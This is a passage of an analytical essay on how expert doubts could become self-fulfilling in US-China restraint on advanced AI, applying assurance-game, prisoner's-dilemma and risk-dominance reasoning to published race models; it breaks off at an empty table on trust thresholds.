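# Self-fulfilling expectations in international cooperation on AI

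## The argument and the games behind it

A self-fulfilling expectation is a belief that helps to make itself true. In international cooperation on artificial intelligence, the concern is with two governments that would each hold back their most dangerous AI development if they were sure the other would too. Neither is sure, so both press ahead, even though both would prefer that neither did. Each can then point to the other's programme as proof that its distrust was justified.

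Holding back could take several forms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a strict one, which would halt the advance of dangerous AI capabilities while letting people keep using current, safe applications. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote the paper, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies catastrophic risks from AI.

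Many informed people doubt that governments would make or keep such an agreement. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Breaking the deadlock*, a report from the London policy institute Chatham House, that the current political economy of AI makes coordination "close to impossible". Katja Grace, on the blog of the research group AI Impacts, describes the extreme difficulty of coordinating against dangerous AI as "common wisdom", and then asks what exactly the difficulty is. If an agreement relies on mutual confidence, such pessimism might worsen its prospects as well as describe them. Whether that is possible depends on what each government stands to gain and lose.

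### Four payoffs, four games

In the simplest model each government has two choices, restraint (hold back or pause dangerous AI development) and racing (press ahead with it). What a government gets depends on both choices, so it faces four possible payoffs:

- R, when both restrain;
- T, when it races and the other restrains;
- P, when both race;
- S, when it restrains and the other races.

The letters stand for reward, temptation, punishment and the sucker's payoff. Each payoff is how much a government values an outcome overall, including money, military advantage and the risk of catastrophe. Two governments with identical laboratories can therefore have different payoffs if one takes the risk of catastrophe more seriously.

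An equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone. Which combinations are equilibria depends on how each government ranks the four payoffs. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, the political scientist Kenneth Oye (1985) compared the games that matter most for relations between states. The table shows these games played once, with both sides ranking the payoffs the same way.

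| Game | Order of payoffs | Equilibria | Best choice for a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Both race | Race, whatever the other does |
| Assurance game (stag hunt) | R > T > P > S | Both restrain; both race | Do what the other does |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | One races and the other restrains | Do the opposite of what the other does |
| Deadlock | P > R, for example T > P > R > S | Both race | Race, whatever the other does |

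Ranking each government's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst) shows how the top two rows differ. In the prisoner's dilemma, a government gets 4 from racing and 3 from restraint if its rival shows restraint, and 2 from racing and 1 from restraint if its rival races. Racing is better in both cases, so both governments race and get 2 each, though mutual restraint would have given them 3 each. The other game swaps the top two payoffs, so mutual restraint (R) is worth 4 and racing against a restrained rival (T) is worth 3. A government now does better to match its rival, whether the rival races or shows restraint. Mutual restraint therefore becomes a second equilibrium, and a government that knows all four of its payoffs still cannot tell what to do until it has formed a view of what its rival will do.

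The assurance game is based on a story in Rousseau's *Discourse on the Origin and the Foundations of Inequality Among Men* (1754). A group of hunters can catch a stag if every man keeps his post. If a hare runs past, any hunter who leaves to chase it will probably eat a little, but the others will lose the stag. Every hunter prefers venison, so his only reason to leave is the fear that someone else will. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) applied the story to states, with mutual disarmament as the stag and an arms race as the chase after hares. As Oye points out, Kenneth Waltz used the story in 1959 to show why states fail to realise interests they share, whereas Rousseau had used it to show that people without a government could cooperate for as long as a common need lasted.

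Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Mutual racing is the worst outcome in this game, worse even than giving way. A government convinced that its rival would race would do best to hold back, so pessimism about the rival would push it towards restraint. The claim that doubts lead to racing therefore assumes that states are in an assurance game, not just that they are rivals.

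Deadlock is the case in which a government prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint. One such government is enough to rule out an agreement, and reassurance will not change its position, because it is not racing out of fear. Oye thought analysts were too slow to consider deadlock, and advised them to suspect it before asking why two states missed a shared interest. He took the point from Harrison Wagner's *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983), which argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the conflicts that scholars use them to explain.

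The warning matters because an outside observer who sees two governments racing cannot tell from their behaviour alone whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in deadlock, or in the worse equilibrium of an assurance game. The governments may not know either. Jervis reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 about railway building near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared three cases, which in the notation above are T (Britain builds alone), S (Russia builds alone) and P (both build). He never considered R (neither builds), and in Jervis's view this omission strongly biased the analysis. A reader could infer that Britain would prefer R to P, since the author conceded that two railways would cost a good deal of money and leave Britain no better off. But a reader could not tell whether Britain would rather have no railways at all or the only one, and that comparison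 separates a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game.

If two states expect to face the same prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with no known last round, each must weigh the immediate gain from racing against the loss of the other's restraint later. Jervis observes that one can then analyse the situation much like a stag hunt. Oye explains that the payoffs must stay roughly the same from round to round for this to work. Decisions about yearly military budgets meet that condition, but a surprise attack does not, because it changes what the victim can do afterwards. A race for advanced AI would resemble a surprise attack if a lead could settle the contest for good.

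### Merton's bank

The idea that a belief can make itself come true is much older than these models, but its usual name comes from *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* by the sociologist Robert Merton (1948). He defined such a prophecy as "in the beginning, a false definition of the situation" that prompts new behaviour, which makes the "originally false conception come true".

In Merton's invented example, the Last National Bank is sound in 1932 when a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their savings, the queue draws more depositors, and within two days the bank is insolvent. No bank can pay out everything it owes at once, so a depositor who waits while the others withdraw may get nothing. Each depositor does best to leave the money in if the others do, and to withdraw if they withdraw. Merton did not use the language of games, but his depositors are in an assurance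 game with many players, and the rumour moves them from the good equilibrium to the bad one.

Merton contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit does not change when people predict its return. Another of his examples, closer to the present subject, is two nations that come to believe war between them is "inevitable". Each answers the other's supposedly offensive moves with defensive ones, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to cause it. Afterwards, the people who predicted the war cite it as proof that they had been right.

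Many banks, though, fail because they have lost their money, and the depositors who run are reacting to the losses. To tell whether a belief caused an outcome or correctly predicted it, Michael Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, asks whether the outcome would change if the belief changed and everything else stayed the same. Millingville's bank would have survived if its depositors had believed in it, but a bankrupt bank would still have been bankrupt. By the same test, an expert who predicts that a treaty between deadlocked governments will collapse makes a correct forecast but doesn't cause the collapse.

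The test is hard to run. Biggs describes how economic historians study bank failures. They check whether a bank's earlier finances and outside economic shocks predict its collapse, and they treat panic as a plausible explanation only for the failures that these factors don't predict. That method needs many banks, but a treaty on advanced AI would be one case, or at most a few.

Biggs refines Merton's definition in two ways that matter for AI. Merton required the belief to be false at the start, but it is often unclear what the truth was before anybody acted, so Biggs also allows arbitrary beliefs, meaning that a different belief would have created a different reality. In an assurance game, the expectation that a rival will race is better described as arbitrary than as false, because there is no settled fact for it to get wrong until the two governments have chosen. Biggs also reserves the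 term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for cases where at least some of the people involved misunderstand the process. British drivers know that they keep left because they expect other drivers to, so he classes their habit as a self-enforcing convention. If two governments understood that each was racing only because it doubted the other, their race would not strictly meet his definition either. The worry about expert doubts would still apply, since a government that understands the process may still have no safe way to stop racing on its own.

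Loss of will is another mechanism. Merton mentions a student so convinced he will fail an examination that he worries instead of studying, and fails. His belief fulfils itself, though he is not trying to anticipate anyone else's conduct. Similarly, ministers who hear that a treaty is hopeless may send junior negotiators, or none, because the effort looks wasted, even if their estimate of what the rival would do under a treaty has not changed. Evidence that the rival will keep its word therefore helps a government that fears restraining itself while the rival races, but does much less for one that has stopped trying.

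### The argument in four premises

Jervis comes close to the argument in a remark about the stag hunt. A hunter may suspect that a companion has misunderstood the plan, cannot resist chasing a rabbit, or distrusts a third hunter. If he voices this suspicion, the others have reason to fear that he will leave his post. That makes them more likely to leave theirs, which gives him more reason to go. Voicing the suspicion is therefore enough to make the hunt more likely to fail. The argument about AI applies this reasoning to two governments, with outside experts voicing the suspicion.

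1. Mutual restraint on AI is stable if each side expects it.
2. The sides' confidence in each other lies near the level at which they would switch to racing.
3. Public doubts from credible experts lower that confidence, and each side knows that the other has heard them.
4. Nothing else that the doubts do offsets this.

Therefore such doubts can tip an agreement into failure.

Premise 1 is a claim about payoffs. It is false if either government is in deadlock, or if either would rather race alone than share in restraint and no prospect of future dealings holds it back. Published opinions on this include both extremes. A chapter of the Chatham House report states that the United States, as home to many of the largest AI companies, "has no incentive to constrain its AI industry". If so, even a firm expectation of Chinese restraint would not change American policy. *Wouldn't some nations reject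 a ban?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, calls AI development "a race to suicide" and predicts that leaders who understood this would sincerely keep a treaty. For leaders who believed this, T would be far below R.

Premise 2 can fail when governments have either ample confidence in each other or very little. With ample confidence, they can hear a lot of pessimism and still restrain. With very little, they are already racing, so further doubts can't cause them to abandon restraint, though they may help to keep an agreement from forming. The confidence a government needs in order to restrain (the confidence threshold) depends on the four payoffs. The "race to suicide" view supports premise 1 most strongly but undercuts premise 2. If everyone dies no matter who builds the dangerous system, a government that restrains while its rival races ends up no worse off than if it had raced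 too. It would therefore need hardly any confidence in its rival to restrain, and expert doubts would have little effect.

The trouble with premise 3 is that experts are not in the hunters' position. A hunter who voices suspicion reveals something about what he himself may do next, but a scholar in London controls no AI programme, so his doubts reveal nobody's plans. The premise is false if governments judge their rivals by their own intelligence and ignore outside commentary, or if the commentary only repeats what they had already assumed. It may also fail because some doubts are not about the rivals' intentions. An expert may doubt that international institutions are strong enough to run a treaty, for example, but that is little evidence of whether Beijing or Washington would cheat. The second half of the premise, that each side knows the other has heard the doubts, matters separately,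 because a government might dismiss the experts and still worry that its rival believes them. That worry could be enough to make it race.

Premise 4 is false if the doubts also do enough good. Merton used the term "suicidal prophecies" for forecasts that fail to come true because people change their behaviour in response. He and Biggs both set them aside, and Biggs remarked that they had attracted little attention. For example, if credible people warn two governments that their arms control treaty will collapse without inspections, the governments might agree to inspections and the treaty might survive.

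## Whether the race for advanced AI is an assurance game

Most people who argue for racing would reject premise 1. They think a government should press ahead with AI even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. In game theory terms, they claim that restraint is a dominated strategy, meaning that racing does better whatever the rival does. This is the case in a prisoner's dilemma but not in an assurance game. Several researchers have modeled the AI race to find out which game it resembles, and their answers depend heavily on a few payoffs that nobody has measured.

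### The case that restraint is dominated

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but first sets out the case for it. That case assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field, is feasible soon, and that whoever controls it while competitors do not will have a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate every other country. It also assumes that a nation's security therefore depends on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is already racing or probably will. The paper represents this view with the payoffs R = 3, T = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, which make a prisoner's dilemma.

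Public versions of the case are blunter. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an advocate who believes that the winner takes all and that there is "no pause button". In October 2025, a public statement called for a ban on superintelligence. In reply, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a plan to build it, with more than $53 billion of investment, and concluded that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) repeats the Alibaba example.

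These arguments all concern a rival that races. They suggest that P is better than S, so a government would rather race alongside its rival than fall behind. But P is better than S in the assurance game too. To show that restraint is dominated, an advocate must also show that T is better than R, meaning that a government would race even if it were certain that its rival had stopped. The slogan "if we don't build it, they will" does not apply to that case. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the advocates' attitude as wanting to stop but being unable to, which fits a government in an assurance game at least as well as one in a prisoner's dilemma.

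There is a serious argument that racing while the rival holds back (T) is better than mutual restraint (R). If the leader in AI could dominate everyone else, a government that raced against a restrained rival would have an excellent chance of winning. If it won, it would never again need to rely on the rival's promises. The rival also could not retaliate afterwards, so the government would lack the usual reason for keeping an agreement it could gain by breaking. The larger and more lasting the winner's advantage, the more the race looks like a prisoner's dilemma.

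Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also starts from a prisoner's dilemma, with the United States and China as the players. Philip Root wrote the paper for RAND, an American policy research organisation. In a single round, mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each side sabotages the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might follow from an AI breakthrough, repeated play, and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition fiercer. Repeated play may not help here because it needs the stable payoffs that Oye described, and a weapon that could end the contest would make them unstable. Root finds conditions for cooperation once he adds risks that accumulate and threaten both sides, such as misuse of AI, its spread to other actors, and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that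 their makers did not intend).

Another RAND model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, has the prisoner's dilemma in its title, but Roussel and colleagues describe it as a bridge between the two views. This is because it includes states' beliefs about the costs of AGI and how soon it will arrive.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing, then revise its payoffs one at a time until they reach an assurance game. The table translates their numbers into the notation used here and adds the payoffs from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024). Only the order of the numbers within a row matters.

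| View of the race | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum: the case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| after counting the dangers of a mutual race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| after doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Borderline |
| after counting the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Assurance game |
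| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Assurance game |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin by listing five catastrophes that a mutual race could cause: misaligned AI seizes power, a small group uses obedient AI to seize power, a country attacks to stop its rival from reaching AGI, a series of smaller shocks ends in collapse, or people gradually hand over control because competition rewards it. A technical solution to misalignment would remove only one of these. Preventing the others also requires laws, treaties and institutional changes, which take more time than a race allows.

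They also argue that racing weakens safety research itself. Much of that research tests whether a system is dangerous, and a developer who cannot risk stopping has little use for the results. If development goes twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next one replaces it.

All of this lowers P from 2 to 1. Mutual racing is now a worse outcome, so an agreement would be worth more, but racing is still the better reply to either choice by the rival. If a government thought the danger so extreme that P fell below S, while T stayed above R, the result would be chicken rather than an assurance game, and a government that expected its rival to race would do best to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge in a footnote that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's dominance, but they set the possibility aside.

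An assurance game requires R to exceed T, so the arguments that matter most are about T, the value of racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to think this value is lower than advocates of racing suppose. Dominance might require systems many levels of capability ahead of a competitor's, and it is unclear whether any country could build such a lead. Foreign spies could steal the leading model and close the gap, since AI companies are not secure against a determined state. A rival about to lose everything could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

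On these grounds, they lower T from 4 to 3, equal to R. They point out that racing is then no longer strictly dominant. But racing still never does worse than restraint, and it does better if the rival races, so a government with any doubt about its rival would race.

The last step, raising R from 3 to 5, produces the assurance game. The justification is that cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, would reduce the dangers of AI and might also ease military tension. This assumes that an agreement would work. Someone who thought that inspections would fail, or that signatories would soon quarrel over them, could accept every earlier step and still leave R at 3.

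A government that came to share experts' doubts about whether international institutions could run an AI treaty might value mutual restraint less. With these numbers, a fall in R from 5 to below 3 would be enough to turn the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma, even if neither government changed its view of the other's intentions.

Katzke and Futerman argue more directly against the value of racing alone. They accept two beliefs of those who favour racing. The first is that superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. From these beliefs, they argue that superintelligence would be extremely dangerous to build, even for the winner.

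An advantage that large would have to overcome other countries' nuclear deterrents, so nuclear-armed rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence and might attack it before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons the rivals might not attack. The rivals might not understand what was at stake, but then they would not be racing, so there would be no reason to race against them. The project might stay secret, though Katzke and Futerman think this is implausible for something so large. Or the rivals might expect to win, in which case the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

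Suppose that the leading state avoids a war. It would then have to control a system more powerful than any army, after developing it at great speed, because slower progress would have let others keep up. If it managed that too, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country, which is an odd way to defend democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state confident of its rival's restraint would choose restraint itself. (In their printed table, read in the usual order, the payoffs for racing alone and restraining alone are the wrong way round for an assurance game. The row above follows their text.)

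In one of their examples, whether the United States builds superintelligence depends on what it expects China to do. The United States is about to build it and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10%. It sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than a loss of control. A government that cared only about survival would build, because 10% is less than 20%. It would hold back if it thought the chance that China would build was below 10%, even though the technology would be just as dangerous.

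The argument is weakest in assuming that states want only to survive. Katzke and Futerman themselves quote Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, who argued in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A government with that ambition would see a benefit in racing alone that a government concerned only with survival would not. If it valued that benefit highly enough and thought the dangers manageable, T would exceed R and the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma.

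### How far the assurance region extends

Roussel and colleagues calculate the four payoffs from a formula instead of assigning them, which makes it possible to see how much of the space of possibilities is an assurance game. Two states each decide whether to pause or to race for superintelligence. Their payoffs depend on four quantities:

- the capability gap, which is how far one state leads the other in resources and research;
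- the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes all);
- the cost of lost control, where a cost of 1 is as bad as winning safely is good;
- technological uncertainty, where a higher value makes a lead in capability a less reliable guide to who will win.

A state that pauses takes every precaution and causes no catastrophe. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the AI it has built, which would harm both states. Roussel and colleagues take the 15% figure from surveys of experts. Among more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale.

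The next table applies their formula to two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty. If one state races while the other is cautious, the racing state wins about 82% of the time instead of half.

| Cost of lost control | R | T | P | S | What each state should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Race, whatever the other does |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 | Do what the other does |
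| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Pause, whatever the other does |

In the top row, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, both states race because a better chance of winning outweighs the risk. At a cost of 3 they are in Trust, an assurance game in which both prefer a mutual pause but each fears pausing alone. At a cost of 10 they are in Safe Harmony, where neither wants to race even if the other does, because the extra chance of winning is not worth the extra chance of disaster. For these two states, Trust covers every cost between about 1.6 and 8.9. Below that range they race and above it they pause, whatever each expects the other to do.

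The remaining world, Subversion, requires one state to be ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both took equal care, and the harm from losing control is 2. The leader then pauses whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and has little to gain from taking risks. The laggard races because it sees this as its only chance to win. Reassurance would not help, because the laggard isn't racing out of fear of what the leader will do.

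A capability gap also shrinks the Trust region. With the other values as in the table, the region disappears once the leader's chance of winning at equal care exceeds about 79%. Beyond that point, if losing control would be bad enough to make the laggard willing to join a pause, the leader would rather pause even if the laggard races. Self-fulfilling races are therefore a danger mainly between states with similar capabilities.

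Roussel and colleagues emphasise that a smaller winner's advantage and greater technological uncertainty both make restraint easier. The formula supports this, but it also shows that these changes narrow the range of costs over which expectations matter. If uncertainty doubles, the Trust region for two equal states runs from a cost of about 0.8 to about 2.2, instead of from 1.6 to 8.9. States then become willing to pause at a lower cost, but the cost at which they would pause regardless of the rival also falls.

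The formula assumes that one state always wins, even when both pause. The value of 0.50 for mutual restraint is an even chance of reaching superintelligence first and safely. The model therefore describes an agreement to proceed carefully after a temporary halt better than it describes an agreement never to build superintelligence. Under a permanent ban, neither state would reach superintelligence, and R would depend on how much each valued the status quo.

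The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. This affiliation matters less for the four worlds, whose algebra anyone can check, than for the paper's final claim that governments are moving towards the region where a moratorium would suit them. The evidence for that claim is that concern has grown since 2023. More than 30,000 people signed an open letter from the institute asking for a six-month pause, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England, and several governments set up AI safety institutes. These events suggest growing worry, but they don't show how bad any government thinks losing control would be, and a government can fund a safety institute while racing. Roussel and colleagues say that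 the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited".

### Racing and pacing when each side can watch the other

In the models above with worked payoffs, each side chooses once. Real developers can slow down, see what happens and speed up again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by economists at MIT and Columbia University, models a race of this kind. The paper appeared in September 2026, shortly after Amodei had called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up.

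1. Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress.
2. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. Neither firm can change it.
3. While the more capable firm is at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Above it, a disaster can strike at any moment, at a rate (the hazard) that may rise with the distance from the threshold. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.
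4. Until then, each firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Both firms gain if they advance together.

If two firms start together on the threshold, both can stay on it by advancing at speed g, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. Pacing carries no risk, but profits grow slowly. If both firms race, profits grow faster, but the firms move further and further past the threshold. To compare pacing with racing, Fudenberg and Koh calculate an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would give racing the same value as the changing rate the firms would actually face. Two cutoffs then divide the possibilities into three regions.

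If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth in profits that both firms enjoy when they race together instead of pacing together, only racing can last. Each firm then prefers a mutual race to mutual pacing (P > R), so this region is a deadlock and not a prisoner's dilemma. A firm can also secure at least the value of a mutual race by racing, whatever its rival does, so promises from the rival would not change its decision.

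If the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α, always racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm ahead of a rival that never slows down would gain by returning to the safe pace for a while, even though it would lose some of its lead.

Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and both firms prefer pacing. A firm that slows down alone gives up growth at the full rate α. If its rival slows down too, the firm gets some of that back, at the rate β, because the rival's progress would have cut into its profits. In this region, slowing down is worthwhile only if the rival does the same, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. The width of the region is (1 − g)β, so expectations matter over a wider range when a rival's progress hurts more.

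Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0, and the effective hazard is 0.9. One firm has a small lead and considers slowing down until its rival catches up. For each unit of its current profit, the leader's prospects are worth about 0.370 if it slows down and the rival then joins it in pacing, 0.345 if it races from the start, and 0.340 if it slows down but the rival keeps racing. The leader therefore benefits from slowing down only if its rival will reciprocate.

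Pacing survives between the cutoffs because each firm can see the other. If one broke away, the other would start racing at once, so neither could benefit from racing alone for long. Jervis compared this kind of repeated interaction to a stag hunt. The payoff from racing alone, T, may be large, but a government that cannot gain it need only compare the payoff from mutual restraint, R, with the payoff from a mutual race, P.

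The temptation to race returns when firms can hide their capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can keep a new model secret for a fixed period before releasing it. During that period, a firm can race while its rival still believes that both are pacing, and gain a lead that the rival cannot remove by racing in response. When the hazard is in the middle range and never rises above the upper cutoff, pacing holds only if the period of secrecy is short enough. When the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing can hold however long the secrecy lasts. They suggest that firms could shorten the period of secrecy by letting outside evaluators examine unreleased models.

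In this version of the model, a race between two equally capable firms is an equilibrium whatever the level of hazard or the length of secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh use a less demanding definition of equilibrium here than for the three regions. The danger depends on the more capable firm, so neither firm can make the world safer by slowing down alone while its rival carries on. Even great danger therefore does not guarantee that the two firms will stop racing.

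It may also be too late to start pacing. Under the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the leader still races if the safety threshold has fallen far enough behind, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and expose the leader to disaster in the meantime. Faster safety research favours pacing, but in the version of the model where risk rises steadily with distance past the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research almost keeps up with the fastest possible development.

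Fudenberg and Koh say very little about governments, though they remark in a footnote that their results "might also apply to US-China AI competition". Some differences between governments and firms would favour restraint. The firms in their model lose only their future profits in a disaster, while a government would lose its country, and they note that players who cared about wider losses would find pacing easier to sustain. Other differences would make restraint harder. Firms reveal their progress when they sell products, whereas a military programme could stay hidden for much longer. Governments may also suffer more than firms from a rival's progress, which would raise β and widen the region in which expectations determine the outcome.

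### When the players see different games

These models mostly assume that both players see the dangers the same way. Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from losing control of AI as an objective fact, the same for both states. They note that states act on their perception of this harm, and they suggest modeling separate beliefs in later work. Their numbers can already be used to work out what could happen if two governments disagreed about it.

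Suppose one of two equally matched governments rates the harm from losing control at 3 and the other rates it at 1. The worried government is in an assurance game and would do whatever its rival did. The other would race regardless. The only equilibrium is therefore a race, and the worried government is right to expect one. Reassurance could not help, and an expert who predicted failure would simply be correct. Suppose instead the second government rates the harm at 10. It will pause regardless, and the first will pause too if it knows this.

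A different problem arises when both governments put the cost at 3 but each believes that the other puts it at 1. Mutual restraint would be stable if they knew each other's real estimates. Instead, each expects the other to race regardless, so it races too. Each then sees the behaviour it predicted and has no reason to revise its belief. The mistake is about what the rival wants, and expert commentary makes many claims about that, such as the Chatham House report's statement that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry. A Chinese official who believed this would rule out American restraint, whatever American leaders said.

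A government's own conduct can create the same impression. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races may convince its opponent that racing is the only way to avoid domination and, falsely, that mutual restraint is not feasible. In 2025 they did not think that a race to AGI had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. They also cited work by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no evidence in Chinese rhetoric or investment that China was pursuing such a race. If he was right, American policymakers who chose to race because they believed China was bound to race could have made that belief self-fulfilling. By Biggs's test, the belief would have been self-fulfilling only if China would have held back had they believed otherwise.

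Perceptions also matter to deterrence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) for states to deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. In the terms used here, the threat lowers T, but only for a government that takes it seriously, so the arrangement works only if leaders on both sides already believe in it. Katzke and Futerman similarly expect the fear of conflict to keep states to an agreement once political leaders share an awareness of how dangerous a race would be.

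Leaders may also weigh outcomes differently from the people they govern. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American administration has to think about the next election, and may make short-term choices that don't serve the country's long-term interests. Two governments whose citizens would all be better off under restraint could still race if their leaders expected holding back to hurt them politically.

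Experts can therefore influence a race in two ways. Warnings that AI could escape human control raise the cost governments attach to a disaster. Doubts about a rival or a treaty lower governments' confidence that restraint would be mutual. Many experts express both, and the effect of the doubts depends on how far governments believe the warnings. If the two equal states above put the cost of a disaster at 1, doubts about the rival make no difference, because both are racing anyway. At a cost of 3, doubts could lead both states to race. At a cost of 10, both would pause even if they expected the other to cheat.

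## How much confidence a state needs, and how treaty terms change it

A government in an assurance game needs only enough confidence in its rival's restraint to make its own restraint the better choice. Treaty terms can change how much confidence is enough, so an agreement with good inspections may survive doubts that would end an informal understanding.

### The confidence threshold

Let p be the probability that a government assigns to its rival's restraint. If the government restrains, it gets R with probability p and S with probability 1 − p. If it races, it gets T with probability p and P with probability 1 − p. Its expected payoffs are therefore:

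- from restraint, pR + (1 − p)S;
- from racing, pT + (1 − p)P.

Restraint is better when p(R − T) is greater than (1 − p)(P − S). Here R − T is what the government gains by matching a rival that restrains, and P − S is what it loses by restraining alone. Solving for p gives the confidence threshold, the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which the government's own restraint pays:

p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

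The order of the payoffs is enough to identify the game, but the government's choice also depends on their sizes, because it is unsure what its rival will do. In an assurance game with the invented payoffs R = 10, T = 6, P = 3 and S = 0, the threshold is 3/7, or about 0.43. A government that puts the chance of its rival's restraint at 0.50 expects 5.0 from restraint and 4.5 from racing, so it restrains. If its confidence falls to 0.35, it expects 3.5 from restraint and 4.05 from racing, so it races, even if the rival's plans haven't changed.

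A fall of the same size from 0.90 to 0.75, or from 0.35 to 0.20, would make no difference, because neither crosses the threshold. This is why the argument about expert doubts needs premise 2.

The confidence threshold also depends on how dangerous governments think AI is. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a race between two equal states is an assurance game when the harm from lost control falls within a certain range. The payoffs imply a threshold of 1 at the bottom of that range, just under one half when the harm is 3, and 0 at the top. Warnings that lead governments to expect more harm therefore lower the confidence they need in each other.

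### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten (1988) used two standards to judge which of two equilibria rational players would choose. By the first, one equilibrium payoff-dominates another if no player does worse in it and at least one does better. In an assurance game, mutual restraint always payoff-dominates mutual racing. With the numbers above, restraint gives each government 10 and racing gives each 3.

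Risk dominance depends on how much a player would lose by being the only one to depart from an equilibrium. A government would lose 4 (R − T) by departing alone from mutual restraint and 3 (P − S) by departing alone from mutual racing. Harsanyi and Selten multiply the two players' losses at each equilibrium, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. The product is 16 for mutual restraint and 9 for mutual racing, so mutual restraint is also risk-dominant.

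When both players have the same payoffs, the test for risk dominance is simpler. If a government has no idea what its rival will do and gives each choice a probability of one half, the action with the higher expected payoff belongs to the risk-dominant equilibrium. Mutual restraint is therefore risk-dominant whenever p* is below 0.5. If T were 8 instead of 6, p* would be 0.6 and mutual racing would be risk-dominant, even though both governments would still prefer mutual restraint.

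Harsanyi and Selten thought that rational players of the stag hunt would choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995 and adopted risk dominance as the standard instead. Under either standard, a government's best choice still depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to show restraint. With T at 6, mutual restraint is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, but a government whose confidence in its rival's restraint is only 0.35 still does better to race.

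### Five ways to make cooperation easier

Three researchers at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), made an early application of this reasoning to AI, looking at companies rather than states. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* asks when a company would keep spending enough on safety if its competitors might cut that spending to move faster. It uses the same comparison of expected payoffs to identify five things that make cooperation more likely. One is greater confidence that others will cooperate, which the paper calls high trust. The other four change the payoffs in ways that lower what it calls the "minimum trust threshold". The table applies each change separately to the example above.

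| Name in Askell and colleagues | Change to the payoffs | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
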